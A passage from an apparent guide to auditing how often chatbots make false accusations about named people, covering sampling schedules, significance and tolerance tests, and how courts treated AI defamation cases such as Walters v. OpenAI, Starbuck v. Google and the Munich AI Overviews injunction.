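| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | Still available in September 2026, but OpenAI later set its shutdown for 14 January 2027 |

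GPT-4.1 was the only model Facchini could retest under the same dated name. Facchini sent it the same prompts and compared nine effects, such as the advantage of an elite university or a female name. Together, the nine effects differed significantly from the year before (p = 0.005). For example, the advantage of an elite university was 0.47 standard deviations in 2025 and 0.37 in 2026. Five weeks later it was 0.38, which suggests that the model varies less over a few weeks than it changed over the year.

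The evidence about which effects changed is weaker. When the analysis treated the 36 founder names as the sample, rather than the thousands of answers, no single effect had changed significantly after correction for the number of tests. In 2025, Facchini's software also didn't record which model the server reported using, so the 2025 model can be identified only from the code that sent the requests.

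Providers give little warning before retiring a model. Facchini found stated notice periods of zero to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both have a policy of giving six months' notice for generally available models, but gave three months for the ones in the study. Providers can also redirect requests for one model to a newer one. Google announced on 8 October 2026 that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so an auditor who kept using the old name would have measured a different model. Even when the model stays the same, the provider can change the software around it. According to its documentation, OpenAI makes infrastructure changes a few times a year that can affect the output, and Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new safety filter.

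Facchini measured bias in investment decisions, so we are only inferring that updates also change the rate of a false accusation. The inference is reasonable because an update can affect a model's answers on any subject. But we can't estimate the change for Averdale from the size of the changes in the study. The elite-university advantage appeared in all 16 test runs on the original pitch, whereas an invented conviction may depend on small differences in probability that any update could remove or create.

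The older DeepSeek model mostly gave elite founders more money, while its successor mostly funded them more often. An accusation could change form in the same way, so related accusations are worth counting separately. If a new model stops mentioning Averdale's conviction and starts mentioning a police investigation, the rate for the target claim will fall to zero, and only the separate count will show the change.

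### A schedule of measurements

The auditor should fix the wordings, the number of answers and the dates before the first round. For Averdale, the auditor might collect 200 answers to each question on the first day of every month, with two rounds before he complains and at least four afterwards. The first two rounds show how much the rate varies when nobody has asked for a correction. Facchini argues that changes to a model should trigger new audits, so the auditor should add a round whenever the provider announces one.

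Besides the usual conditions of each query, the auditor saves the model name in the request and, where the service returns one, the model name in the response. A mismatch is a clear warning that the model may have changed, though it may also have changed if the names match.

The grading has to stay constant as well. If the auditor uses one model grader in March and a newer one in June, a difference between the graders' false-alarm rates can look like a change in the chatbot. The safest method is to keep all the answers, mix the rounds together, and have the same coders or the same grader label them without seeing the dates.

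The audit also needs control claims, which nobody has asked the provider to correct. They show whether the chatbot has changed in general. Suppose the rate for the leading question, "Was Colin Averdale convicted of fraud?", falls from 15% to 2% after Averdale's complaint. The table shows two possible results for the 40 control accountants.

| | Before | After, if only Averdale's rate fell | After, if everyone's rate fell |
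|---|---|---|---|
| Averdale | 30 of 200 (15%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| 40 control names | 1,120 of 8,000 (14%) | 1,104 of 8,000 (13.8%) | 160 of 8,000 (2%) |

In the first case, something has changed for Averdale in particular, probably because of his complaint. In the second, the chatbot has become better at rejecting suggestions that anyone committed a crime, which also benefits the other accountants. The complaint may have had nothing to do with that improvement.

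The same controls can't show a general decline with the neutral question, because they started at 0 of 8,000 and can't fall. For that question, the auditor needs errors that the chatbot makes regularly, such as often giving the wrong university for another accountant. Every round should also include the person with a well-documented fraud conviction. If the chatbot stops mentioning that conviction too, it may have stopped discussing crime in general.

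### Comparing before with after

Suppose the neutral question produced the accusation in 6 of 200 answers just before the complaint and in 0 of 200 a month later. Fisher's exact test asks how surprising this split would be if the rate hadn't changed. In that case, any six of the 400 answers would have been equally likely to contain the accusations. The chance that all six would come from the first 200 is

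C(200, 6) ÷ C(400, 6) ≈ 0.015

The opposite split, with all six in the second batch, would have been just as extreme. Adding its probability gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03.

A result of zero in 200 is fairly good evidence that the rate fell, so the auditor can report a reduction, but it doesn't show that the model has stopped making the accusation. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, half the original estimate. The 95% interval for the fall, combined from the Wilson intervals for the two rates, is about 0.5 to 6.4 percentage points.

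The result is also fragile. With five accusations in the first batch instead of six, the p-value would have been 0.06. If the true rate before the complaint was 3% and the correction worked perfectly, two batches of 200 would give a p-value below 0.05 only 56% of the time. Batches of 500 would do so more than 99% of the time. A partial correction is harder to detect, and the auditor needs about 1,500 answers in each batch for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 1.5%.

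The answers that prompted the complaint can't serve as the baseline, because the next batch of answers would probably contain fewer accusations even if the provider did nothing.

### Testing against a tolerance

Since harmless answers can't prove a rate of zero, the auditor can choose a tolerance, the highest rate at which the problem would still count as fixed, and test whether the true rate is below it. The table applies a 1% tolerance to several results.

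| Result | Exact 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 200 | 1.1% to 6.4% | The claim persists |
| 0 of 200 | 0% to 1.8% | Undecided |
| 2 of 400 | 0.06% to 1.8% | Undecided |
| 0 of 400 | 0% to 0.9% | The rate is below the tolerance |

If the accusation appears in 0 of 200 answers, Averdale needs more answers before it can claim that the accusation persists, and so does the provider before it can claim to have fixed it. Similarly, finding no significant difference between two dates doesn't show that nothing changed. Facchini tested whether each of GPT-4.1's nine effects had stayed the same to within 0.20 standard deviations over the year, and could confirm this for only five of them. With a limit of 0.10, Facchini could confirm it for none.

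The right tolerance depends on how many people ask. If 300 people a year ask about Averdale, a rate of 1% means about three accusations a year. If people ask two million questions a year about a television presenter, the same rate means 20,000. The auditor should set the tolerance before seeing the results, since either side could otherwise choose one that suits it.

### Checking the results as they arrive

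An auditor who runs a significance test every month will eventually get a false alarm. If each of 12 independent tests has a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Running a single test at the end of the year avoids this added risk, but Averdale would like results sooner.

Some tests let the auditor check the results after every answer. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) develops one to catch providers that overcharge. Customers usually pay for each token, but only the provider sees which tokens the model generated. A dishonest provider could bill "Morocco" as three tokens when the model generated it as one.

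For each answer, their auditor takes the number of tokens on the bill and subtracts an estimate of how many the model would use on average for the same text. The difference, E, is the evidence from that answer. A running score M starts at 1, and after the i-th answer it becomes

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λᵢEᵢ)

where λ determines how much weight the evidence gets. If the provider is honest, E averages zero and the score has no tendency to grow. It then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long the game lasts. The auditor can therefore check the score after every answer and accuse the provider once it passes 20, with at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest one. In experiments with several open models, Velasco and colleagues detected overcharging within about 70 answers.

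Their test needs the model's token probabilities, but an assertion-rate audit can use the same idea with only coded answers. To test whether the rate is above a tolerance of 1%, the auditor can replace E with 0.99 for an assertion and −0.01 for any other answer. If the suspected rate is 3%, a suitable λ is about 2.02. Each assertion then multiplies the score by 3, and each other answer multiplies it by about 0.98. Six assertions in 200 answers would bring the score to about 14, so the auditor would have to continue. Because this version lets the auditor stop at any time, it needs more answers than a test planned for exactly 200, which would already have given a p-value of 1.6%.

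To show that the rate has fallen below 1%, the auditor reverses the bet. For example, the auditor could multiply the score by 1.0091 for each harmless answer and by 0.1 for each answer that makes the accusation. The score passes 20 after 332 answers if none makes the accusation, or after 587 if one does. If the auditor fixed the sample size in advance, 299 answers would be enough in the first case and 473 in the second.

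A score above 20 shows only that the rate was below 1% for at least part of the sampling period. If the provider replaces the model halfway through, the harmless answers from the old model will still count toward the score. The auditor should therefore reset the score to 1 after every known change.

### What each correction changes

A provider can lower the rate in several ways that look alike to a client. In a 2024 case, OpenAI said that it could block certain prompts but couldn't correct the underlying data, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Such a name filter checks the question or the answer for "Colin Averdale" and stops the chatbot from replying if it finds the name. The assertion rate falls to zero at once, but so does the rate of accurate answers about him and about the builder in Leeds. A misspelt name, or a question about "the accountant on the corner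 of my street", may get past the filter. When the filter does block an answer, the auditor can't see what the model would otherwise have written.

The effect of web search depends on how often the chatbot searches and what it finds. Suppose it searches for 98% of questions about Averdale and never accuses him when it does, but still accuses him in 3% of the remaining answers. The overall rate is then

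0.98 × 0% + 0.02 × 3% = 0.06%

The model would assert the falsehood in about one answer in 1,700, so an audit of 200 answers would have an 89% chance of finding no instance of it. If the search service failed for a day, the rate would return to 3%.

Retraining is the only one of these corrections that changes the model itself. The developer might train it further on examples in which it describes Averdale accurately or answers that it has no information about him. But those examples cover only some questions, so the model may answer those well and still make the accusation when someone asks in another language or presupposes a prison sentence. A later version trained without the examples could also make the accusation again.

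An auditor can sometimes tell the corrections apart by varying the conditions. The rates in this table are invented.

| Question and settings | Before | After a name filter | After adding search | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is Colin Averdale?", usual settings | 3% | 0% | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| The same question, search off | 3% | 0% | 3% | 0.1% |
| A description of him without his name, search off | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

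A client needs only the first row. The other two rows show how much protection would remain if the filter or the search stopped working. An outsider can't always fill them in, because a consumer app may not let users turn search off, and the developer interface may not have the same filter.

Courts can also order a correction without specifying how to make it. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that on 28 May 2026 a Munich court barred Google from repeating specific false claims about two publishers in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. One new summary containing a banned claim would show that the claim had returned. An auditor who found none could only put an upper limit on how often the banned claims appear for the searches they tried.

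### The Holmen complaint

ChatGPT falsely called Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, a child murderer, and noyb and OpenAI disagree about whether search is a sufficient correction. Holmen contacted OpenAI and received what noyb describes as a template answer. On 20 March 2025, noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority (noyb, 2025). The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the European data protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay.

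OpenAI told Euronews that online search had since made ChatGPT more accurate. noyb concedes in its complaint that search might make the false answer less likely, but maintains that the false information is still in the system, Dawn reported. One of its lawyers argued that a company can't just "hide" false information from users while still processing it internally, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. noyb therefore asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model. It also asked the authority to restrict OpenAI's use of Holmen's data in the meantime and to consider a fine.

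The disagreement is partly about what "inaccurate data" means for a language model. If it means the answers people read, the relevant measurement is the rate with ordinary settings, and search could be a remedy. If it also covers what the model has learned, the rate with search off is more relevant. Even that rate would not show what the model has learned, because a model can invent a murder without having stored any false statement about the person. noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting Holmen's name with a murder case, so invention is at least plausible.

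Nobody has published either rate, or the rate before the change. noyb told The Decoder that other accounts could reproduce the answer, but released no evidence. The Decoder could not reproduce it with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and did not report how many times it tried. noyb says the memory feature was off, but Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same conversation, and noyb has not published those messages. If OpenAI no longer runs the version Holmen used, outsiders can no longer measure the rate before the correction.

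noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026. The last entry in its log, from 30 June 2025, describes Ireland's Data Protection Commission as the lead authority. noyb had tried to avoid this by arguing that OpenAI's Irish office had no substantial power over how ChatGPT works.

### Keene v. Google

Unlike the Holmen complaint, James Keene's lawsuit includes a series of dated answers from before and after he complained. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. He then helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, in exchange for a pardon, and his conviction was later expunged. His memoir became the television series *Black Bird*.

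According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Keene alleges that at least four AI Overviews made false statements about him between 24 May and 27 June 2025. Three appeared after a search for "Jimmy Keene net worth" and one after "Is Jimmy Keene still alive". The Overviews cited Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia page didn't contain the false statements. The model may have confused Keene with Hall. Keene says he complained to Google on 27 May, on 31 May and after 27 June, and that Google apologised each time.

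On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois allowed the case to continue over the three answers stating that Keene had been given a life sentence. The judge had to assume at that stage that Keene's account was true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the answers appeared as he describes. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, under docket number 1:25-cv-11431. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) lists the newer answers included in that complaint.

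| Date | What Keene says the AI Overview stated | Repeats the life sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| May and June 2025 | He is serving a life sentence without parole, in one version for murdering three women | Yes |
| 15 June 2026 | He is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina | Yes |
| 8 July 2026 | He was a "successful drug/gun dealer" | No |
| 27 September 2026 | He is a "former drug-dealing kingpin" | No |
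| 28 September 2026 | He received ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy | No |

Keene argues that Google failed to correct the misinformation for 17 months after he first gave it notice, which matters for legal fault. If his dates are right, the life-sentence claim could still appear in Google's summaries a year after his complaints, so whatever Google did had not removed it. But the evidence that this claim persisted after notice is mainly the answer from 15 June 2026. The three later answers contain different accusations, which partly overlap with his real conviction. They suggest that Google's summaries still contained errors about him, but an auditor would count each accusation as a separate target claim.

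The list also leaves out the harmless answers. Keene and the people around him had reason to keep the false summaries but not to count the others. The amended complaint names several people who saw the same or similar results, which could mean that the rate was high or that Google had stored one summary and shown it to all of them.

The dates are consistent with several explanations. The life-sentence claim may have appeared in a steady share of summaries from May 2025 onwards, which would suggest that Google's corrections had no effect. Or it may have disappeared after the apologies and returned with a later model, in which case the correction worked until an update reversed it. Sampling the summaries for the two original searches each month, starting with the first complaint, could have shown which happened.

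## How courts have treated evidence of repeated false answers

Suppose Colin Averdale takes a lawyer his audit, which shows that the chatbot accused him of fraud in 6 of 200 answers to "Who is Colin Averdale?" and never accused the 40 control accountants. The lawyer will ask who else read the accusation, whether a reader would have believed it, what the provider did wrong and how the accusation harmed him. An assertion rate can help answer these questions, but it can't settle any of them alone. Courts have decided only a few cases about false answers from AI systems, mostly using chat logs and screenshots as evidence.

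### What a claimant has to prove

Defamation law covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. The details vary by country and by American state. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams lists five elements for Delaware. The statement must be defamatory, it must refer to the claimant, someone must have communicated it to a third party, the third party must have been able to understand its defamatory character, and the claimant must have suffered injury. Lawyers call the communication "publication", but one recipient is enough, so an answer in a private chat can count.

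American claimants usually have to prove fault as well. For a private person this generally means negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant, with or without ill will, knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

| What the claimant must show | Audit results that bear on it | Other evidence needed |
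|---|---|---|
| The statement is about the claimant | Answers to questions that distinguish him from his namesakes | Little, if the answers give his job and town |
| Someone else received it | The assertion rate for ordinary questions | The provider's logs, or a witness |
| A reasonable reader would take it as fact | The full text of the answers, with any hedges and on-screen warnings | What the actual reader knew |
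| The provider was at fault | Dated rates from before and after a complaint | What the company's staff knew, and what precautions other companies take |
| It caused damage | An estimate of exposure | Clients or lenders who acted on the accusation |

The results for the control names could help either side. If the chatbot accuses every accountant of fraud, the provider can argue that nobody at the company intended to harm Averdale in particular. But Averdale could use the same result to argue that the provider released a carelessly designed product.

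### Answers the claimant asked for

Averdale's auditor, a third party, received six answers containing the accusation. But Averdale hired the auditor to ask, and the auditor already knew the accusation was false, so a defendant will object that the answers harmed nobody and that Averdale invited them.

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats consent to a publication as a complete defence, except when people honestly investigate what a defamer has been saying about them and receive the statement again. An audit that uses ordinary questions after a client's complaint looks like such an investigation, but a prompt designed to provoke a new accusation probably doesn't. The *Starbuck* opinion doesn't address these rules, and it is uncertain how courts will apply them to chatbots.

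English law has moved in the defendant's favour. In 1849 a court let the Duke of Brunswick sue over an old newspaper that his own agent had bought for him. In 2005 the Court of Appeal stopped Yousef Jameel's claim against Dow Jones because only five people in England had opened the material, and three of them were connected with him. Since the Defamation Act 2013, an English claimant must also show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. Six answers to Averdale's own auditor would not meet that test.

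The audit is still useful as evidence of what the chatbot was likely to tell other people who asked the same question in the same period. Averdale also has a better witness in the prospective client who took the first screenshot, who can testify to having read the accusation, believed it and hired another accountant. That would prove publication and some damage, however low the assertion rate was.

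### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, also had a witness, the journalist Frederick Riehl, but Riehl hadn't believed what he read. On 3 May 2023 Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives one party's account of the conversation, but it cites the chat logs line by line.

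Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and entered a link to the complaint instead. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't read documents online. He sent the link again, and ChatGPT invented a summary in which the foundation's treasurer had embezzled money. When he asked once more, it named the treasurer as Mark Walters.

*Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, the law firm Loeb & Loeb's account of the case, says the false summary came "after repeated attempts". According to OpenAI's description of the log, the chatbot refused once, then gave a false summary that named nobody, then gave the one that named Walters. An auditor would need this sequence because the whole conversation up to that point was the prompt that produced the accusation. Riehl hadn't asked a leading question, since he hadn't mentioned Walters or embezzlement. But few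 people seeking information about Walters would send a chatbot the same unreadable link three times.

The next day, Riehl and Walters each re-entered the original prompts word for word, and neither got the accusation. OpenAI stressed that there was no evidence of ChatGPT ever repeating the error, which it called a "momentary misstep". But these retries are a very weak measure of how often ChatGPT would make the accusation. If each man tried once, the two results rule out only rates above about 78%, at 95% confidence. Even if ChatGPT accused Walters in half of all such conversations, there would be a one-in-four chance of neither man seeing the accusation.

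On 19 May 2025 the Georgia court granted summary judgment for OpenAI, deciding the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. The court gave three grounds, and the failed attempts to reproduce the answer were not among them.

The first was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact, because ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link, its training data ended before the lawsuit began, and OpenAI displayed warnings about errors. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, and within about an hour and a half he had confirmed that this summary was false. He testified, however, that he briefly wondered whether ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit against Walters, which OpenAI addressed in a footnote.

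The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that was known to make things up. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reply that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he hadn't challenged OpenAI's expert, who described its efforts as industry-leading. The court also held that he was a public figure and had no evidence of actual malice.

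The third ground was damages. Walters admitted that the answer hadn't harmed him. He also couldn't get punitive damages, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

A high assertion rate wouldn't have won Walters the case. Even if ChatGPT had made the accusation in every conversation, its only known reader would still have disbelieved it, and Walters would still have conceded that he lost nothing. A rate might have helped him show negligence, but only alongside evidence that other companies' chatbots had lower rates. For example, if ChatGPT had accused him in 3% of conversations and comparable chatbots had done so in 0.1%, he could have argued that reasonable precautions existed and OpenAI hadn't taken them.

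Eric Goldman's blog argues that the case was too weak to teach us much about AI companies' liability. It also criticises the court's approach to fault, because OpenAI is so large that it effectively sets the industry standard and will probably always meet it. If warnings are enough to defeat a claim, almost no one could win a case over a chatbot that displays them.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google in October 2025. His complaint lists and dates 22 false statements that he says Google's AI tools made about him between 14 August and 17 October that year. Google hasn't argued that any of them is true.

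The list is longer and better documented than a single screenshot, but its statements make several different claims. Four of them, from 15, 20, 21 and 27 August, link Starbuck to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Only one, from 17 October, says he shot a man in the leg. Others allege sexual assault, stalking, various convictions and a false claim of military service. The riot claim appeared on several days, which suggests that it was more than a single chance output. But the complaint doesn't count the answers that omitted the claim, so it doesn't show how often the model made it.

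Google also says that the complaint doesn't disclose the prompts, and that Starbuck misused developer tools to induce false answers, according to Particle News' *Google moves to dismiss Robby Starbuck defamation suit over AI outputs*. Starbuck's lawyer rejected this as "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming". Disclosing the prompts would do much to settle the dispute. If "Who is Robby Starbuck?" produced the accusations, ordinary users were probably reading them too, but accusations that appeared only after a long and hostile conversation in a developer tool would be much weaker evidence of what other people saw.

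Two people who approached Starbuck in 2025 provide better evidence of publication. Volokh's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* quotes the complaint's account of both meetings. One of the two people was a woman whose mothers' group had been discussing whether to support his business causes. A member had looked him up with Google's AI and found a biography that mentioned assault allegations. The other was a stranger who believed, from what he had read on Google's AI, that Starbuck had taken part in the riot. The complaint names neither person, and Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged in court that both would eventually have to be identified and questioned.

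On 24 July 2026, Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the case. At that stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the claimant could conceivably win. Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams pointed out that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence about the warnings and the reader. In Delaware, too, it's enough that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, so the claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone believed it.

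The dates matter most in deciding fault. Starbuck says he complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and that Google's legal department received his letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after those letters. If they identified the same falsehoods, and the people responsible for the AI's output read them and did nothing, a jury might infer actual malice. But the court hasn't seen the letters. Adams held only that this version of events was possible, and that Starbuck would eventually have to prove what the responsible people at Google knew.

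Audit rounds before and after each letter could have strengthened this part of the case. A list of later falsehoods shows that the AI still made false statements after the letters, but not whether Google had made them less common. A few more examples would be poor evidence that Google had ignored him if the rate for the riot claim had fallen from 20% to 0.1%, but much more damaging if it had stayed at 20%.

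### The figure of 2,843,917 users

According to the complaint, Google's AI produced a statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck couldn't describe the AI as a habitual liar and then rely on its word for this number.

That is a good objection to the number, but it didn't succeed at this stage. Adams reasoned that the AI might track its users, might have counted them correctly, and might have reported the count without manipulation by Starbuck. Rejecting the number would have meant drawing an inference in Google's favour, which the rules forbid on a motion to dismiss. Adams then inferred that at least some of the 22 statements had reached some of those users. In another statement, the AI had supposedly admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. She called that theory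 sensational but allowed it to stand until the parties had gathered evidence.

The ruling doesn't establish that the chatbot's number was accurate. Adams wrote that Starbuck might find it challenging to prove later that third parties had received the statements. Volokh, writing before the ruling, called such chatbot admissions "red herrings" and doubted that they were evidence of the facts. An admission normally counts against a company because someone who speaks for it is reporting what they know. But unless Google had connected the chatbot to its usage records, the model had no data on which to base a count.

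Even if the number were exact, it would include everyone who had received any false information about Starbuck, even just a wrong birthday, and not only those who had received one of the 22 statements in the lawsuit.

An auditor could easily test this kind of claim by asking the chatbot, in 200 new conversations, how many users had received false information about Starbuck, and then asking the same about an invented person. If the figures varied widely, or if the chatbot gave an equally exact count for the invented person, the figures would almost certainly be made up. A consistent figure would be only limited evidence that the count was real, because news reports have published the number and a chatbot with web search could copy it.

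Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has more conventional evidence that people read a false answer about it. It sued Google in 2025 over AI Overviews that said the state's attorney general was suing the contractor, and it says customers cancelled contracts as a result. A customer who confirms this can testify to both publication and damage. By the end of 2025, no court had ruled on whether the overviews were defamatory.

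### The Munich injunction

A German court has gone further than any of these American courts, on very little evidence of how often the answer appeared. The judgment of 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), concerns two related publishers. When someone searched Google for the name of their online shop with the autocomplete suggestion "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), an AI Overview answered "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices.

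The publishers submitted two versions of the overview, from 20 and 26 January 2026, as attachments to emails. They added a printout of a similar one from 10 February, eight days after their lawyers had complained. The court found this evidence sufficient. The publishers wanted an interim injunction, for which a German claimant has to make the facts credible, meaning roughly more likely than not. The court didn't discuss in its judgment whether any customer had seen the overviews.

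Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information. German courts have long treated search engines this way, and hold them liable only if they fail to act after a complaint about an obvious violation. The Munich court gave three main reasons for treating the overviews as Google's own statements. First, the overviews reworded and restructured the results. Second, they contained claims that none of the linked pages made, including that the publishers were connected to companies others had accused of running subscription traps. The first source cited didn't mention the publishers. Third, if Google weren't responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because no website had made those claims.

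The court also rejected the argument that users know they should check AI answers. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which many people read without turning to the article. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. In the Georgia case, by contrast, the warnings helped OpenAI win, although Riehl was also an unusually well-informed reader.

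Under German law, someone who directly causes this kind of harm can face an injunction without being at fault, so the publishers didn't have to prove what anyone at Google knew. Google also had to show that several of the most damaging factual claims were true, and it couldn't. The court banned eight statements about one publisher and seven about the other. It refused to ban two more, one because the publishers hadn't disproved a relatively harmless claim that they worked with a debt collection agency, and the other because it didn't appear in either overview.

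Finally, Google argued that changes to its system had fixed the problem and that newer overviews even warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The Munich court accepted that the old texts no longer appeared, but held that the algorithms might produce them again. Google also hadn't signed a binding promise to stop, backed by a penalty. The variability of AI answers therefore counted against Google, whereas OpenAI had used it to present the accusation against Walters as a one-off. Even a large audit with no false answers might not have helped Google, because it would have shown only that the rate was low.

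Google said it would appeal, according to the news report *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. Other German courts have been more cautious. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a 1 June decision in which a Berlin court did not treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial communication, because users understand them as summaries of other websites. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so it doesn't directly contradict the Munich ruling. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful but dismissed the case because the summary was not false, PPC Land reports.

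### Measuring compliance with a ban

Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction. The injunction sets no tolerated rate, so Google would not comply if its model asserted the falsehood in even 0.01% of answers.

Google had objected that the publishers' request was too vague because it didn't specify the search terms. LG München I replied that the search terms weren't needed to define the ban, since the overviews showed which statements were at issue. An auditor checking compliance therefore can't rely on the original search alone. The prompt set should also include the publishers' names by themselves, other autocomplete suggestions, and ordinary questions about cancelling a subscription.

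The auditor also needs rules for paraphrases. German courts generally extend a ban to statements with essentially the same content, so a summary that replaced "subscription traps" with "hidden subscriptions" could still violate it. A summary that reported complaints about slow deliveries probably wouldn't. A lawyer should help write these rules, because the auditor is trying to predict what a court would count as a violation.

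The publishers need only one well-documented overview to show a violation, but Google needs an extremely low rate to be confident that there will be none. Suppose people make 10,000 relevant searches a year. For a 95% chance that no overview contains a banned statement, the rate p has to satisfy

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.95

which gives a rate of about 5 in a million. By the rule of three, Google would need about 584,000 test overviews without a single banned statement to show that the rate was that low. That is 58 tests for every real search.

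Checking each real overview before anyone sees it would take far less work. The court suggested something similar when it said that Google could compare its overviews with the pages they were based on. But a filter also makes mistakes. If 1% of overviews contained a banned statement and the filter caught 99% of those, an average of one a year would still get through, with a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. Google could lower the risk further by not showing AI Overviews for searches that mention the publishers.

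The number of violations may also be hard to count. If Google generated one overview containing the claim, stored it and showed it to 1,000 people, an auditor estimating the assertion rate would treat it as one draw from the model. The injunction sets a maximum fine for each violation but doesn't specify whether this would be one violation or many.

### Standards of proof are not assertion rates

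These cases involve several standards of proof, which can look like thresholds for an assertion rate.

| Standard | Where it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | A complaint in a Delaware court | Google's AI may have counted its users correctly |
| Plausible | A complaint in an American federal court | James Keene's claim over the false life sentence |
| More likely than not | Most facts in an American or English civil trial | A client received the accusation |
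| Clear and convincing | An American public figure's proof of actual malice | The responsible people at Google knew the statements were false |

Adams cites earlier decisions that place the federal test between possibility and probability. A federal court might therefore have been less willing to accept the chatbot's figure of 2,843,917 users. She also corrects Google's suggestion that Starbuck's complaint already had to meet the clear and convincing standard, which applies later, when he has to prove his case.

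These standards all describe how sure a court must be that something is true, and an assertion rate is one fact it might have to be sure about. Suppose a larger audit finds 300 accusations in 10,000 answers about Averdale. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7% to 3.4%, so a court could be very confident that the chatbot accuses him in about 3% of its answers. The rate doesn't need to exceed 50% for him to prove it on the balance of probabilities.

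Publication can also be more likely than not even when the assertion rate is low. If a model makes the accusation in 3% of its answers to a question and 23 people ask it independently, the chance that at least one of them receives the accusation is just over 50%. With 300 people, at least one is almost certain to receive it.

A court might still want more than this arithmetic. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver said that a bus had forced her off the road, and only one company was licensed to run buses on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the mathematical chances weren't enough to show that the bus belonged to that company. Averdale's evidence would be more specific, because the audit would have tested the same chatbot with the same question. But a client's saved answer or the provider's logs would make his case much stronger.

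The rate is even less closely tied to the legal standard for fault. A chatbot could make a false accusation in 60% of its answers without anyone at the company knowing, and a public figure would have no proof of actual malice. A rate of 1% could be much more serious if the responsible staff had read a detailed complaint, confirmed that the claim was false and decided to leave it. No fixed rate establishes negligence either, because negligence depends on what a careful provider could reasonably have done.

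An expert witness should also avoid presenting a 95% confidence interval as 95% proof, because the interval doesn't account for the chance that the coders misread the answers, that the provider treated the auditor's account differently, or that the accusation is true.

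## What evidence an incident claim needs

Most people who find a false accusation about themselves in a chatbot's answer will never sue. Colin Averdale is more likely to complain to the provider, talk to a journalist or report it to a public database of AI failures. Each of these would be an incident claim, a public or formal statement that an AI system produced a particular harmful output. The evidence he needs depends on how much he claims. A client's screenshot may support the claim that the chatbot accused him of fraud once, but not that it does so repeatedly.

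### Six claims and the evidence for each

The results in this table are invented.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Strongest sentence an auditor may write | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output occurred once | An authentic copy of the conversation, and evidence that the accusation is false | "On 3 March the chatbot told a client that Averdale had a fraud conviction. Court and police records show none." | "The chatbot says Averdale is a fraudster." |
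| It can be reproduced | Another assertion in a fresh conversation, with the number of attempts | "The same question produced the accusation again on the 31st attempt." | "Anyone who asks will see the accusation." |
| It occurs at an estimated rate | A planned number of fresh answers, coded under written rules | "It appeared in 6 of 200 answers to 'Who is Colin Averdale?' (3%, 95% interval 1.1% to 6.4%)." | "The chatbot accuses him in 3% of conversations about him." |
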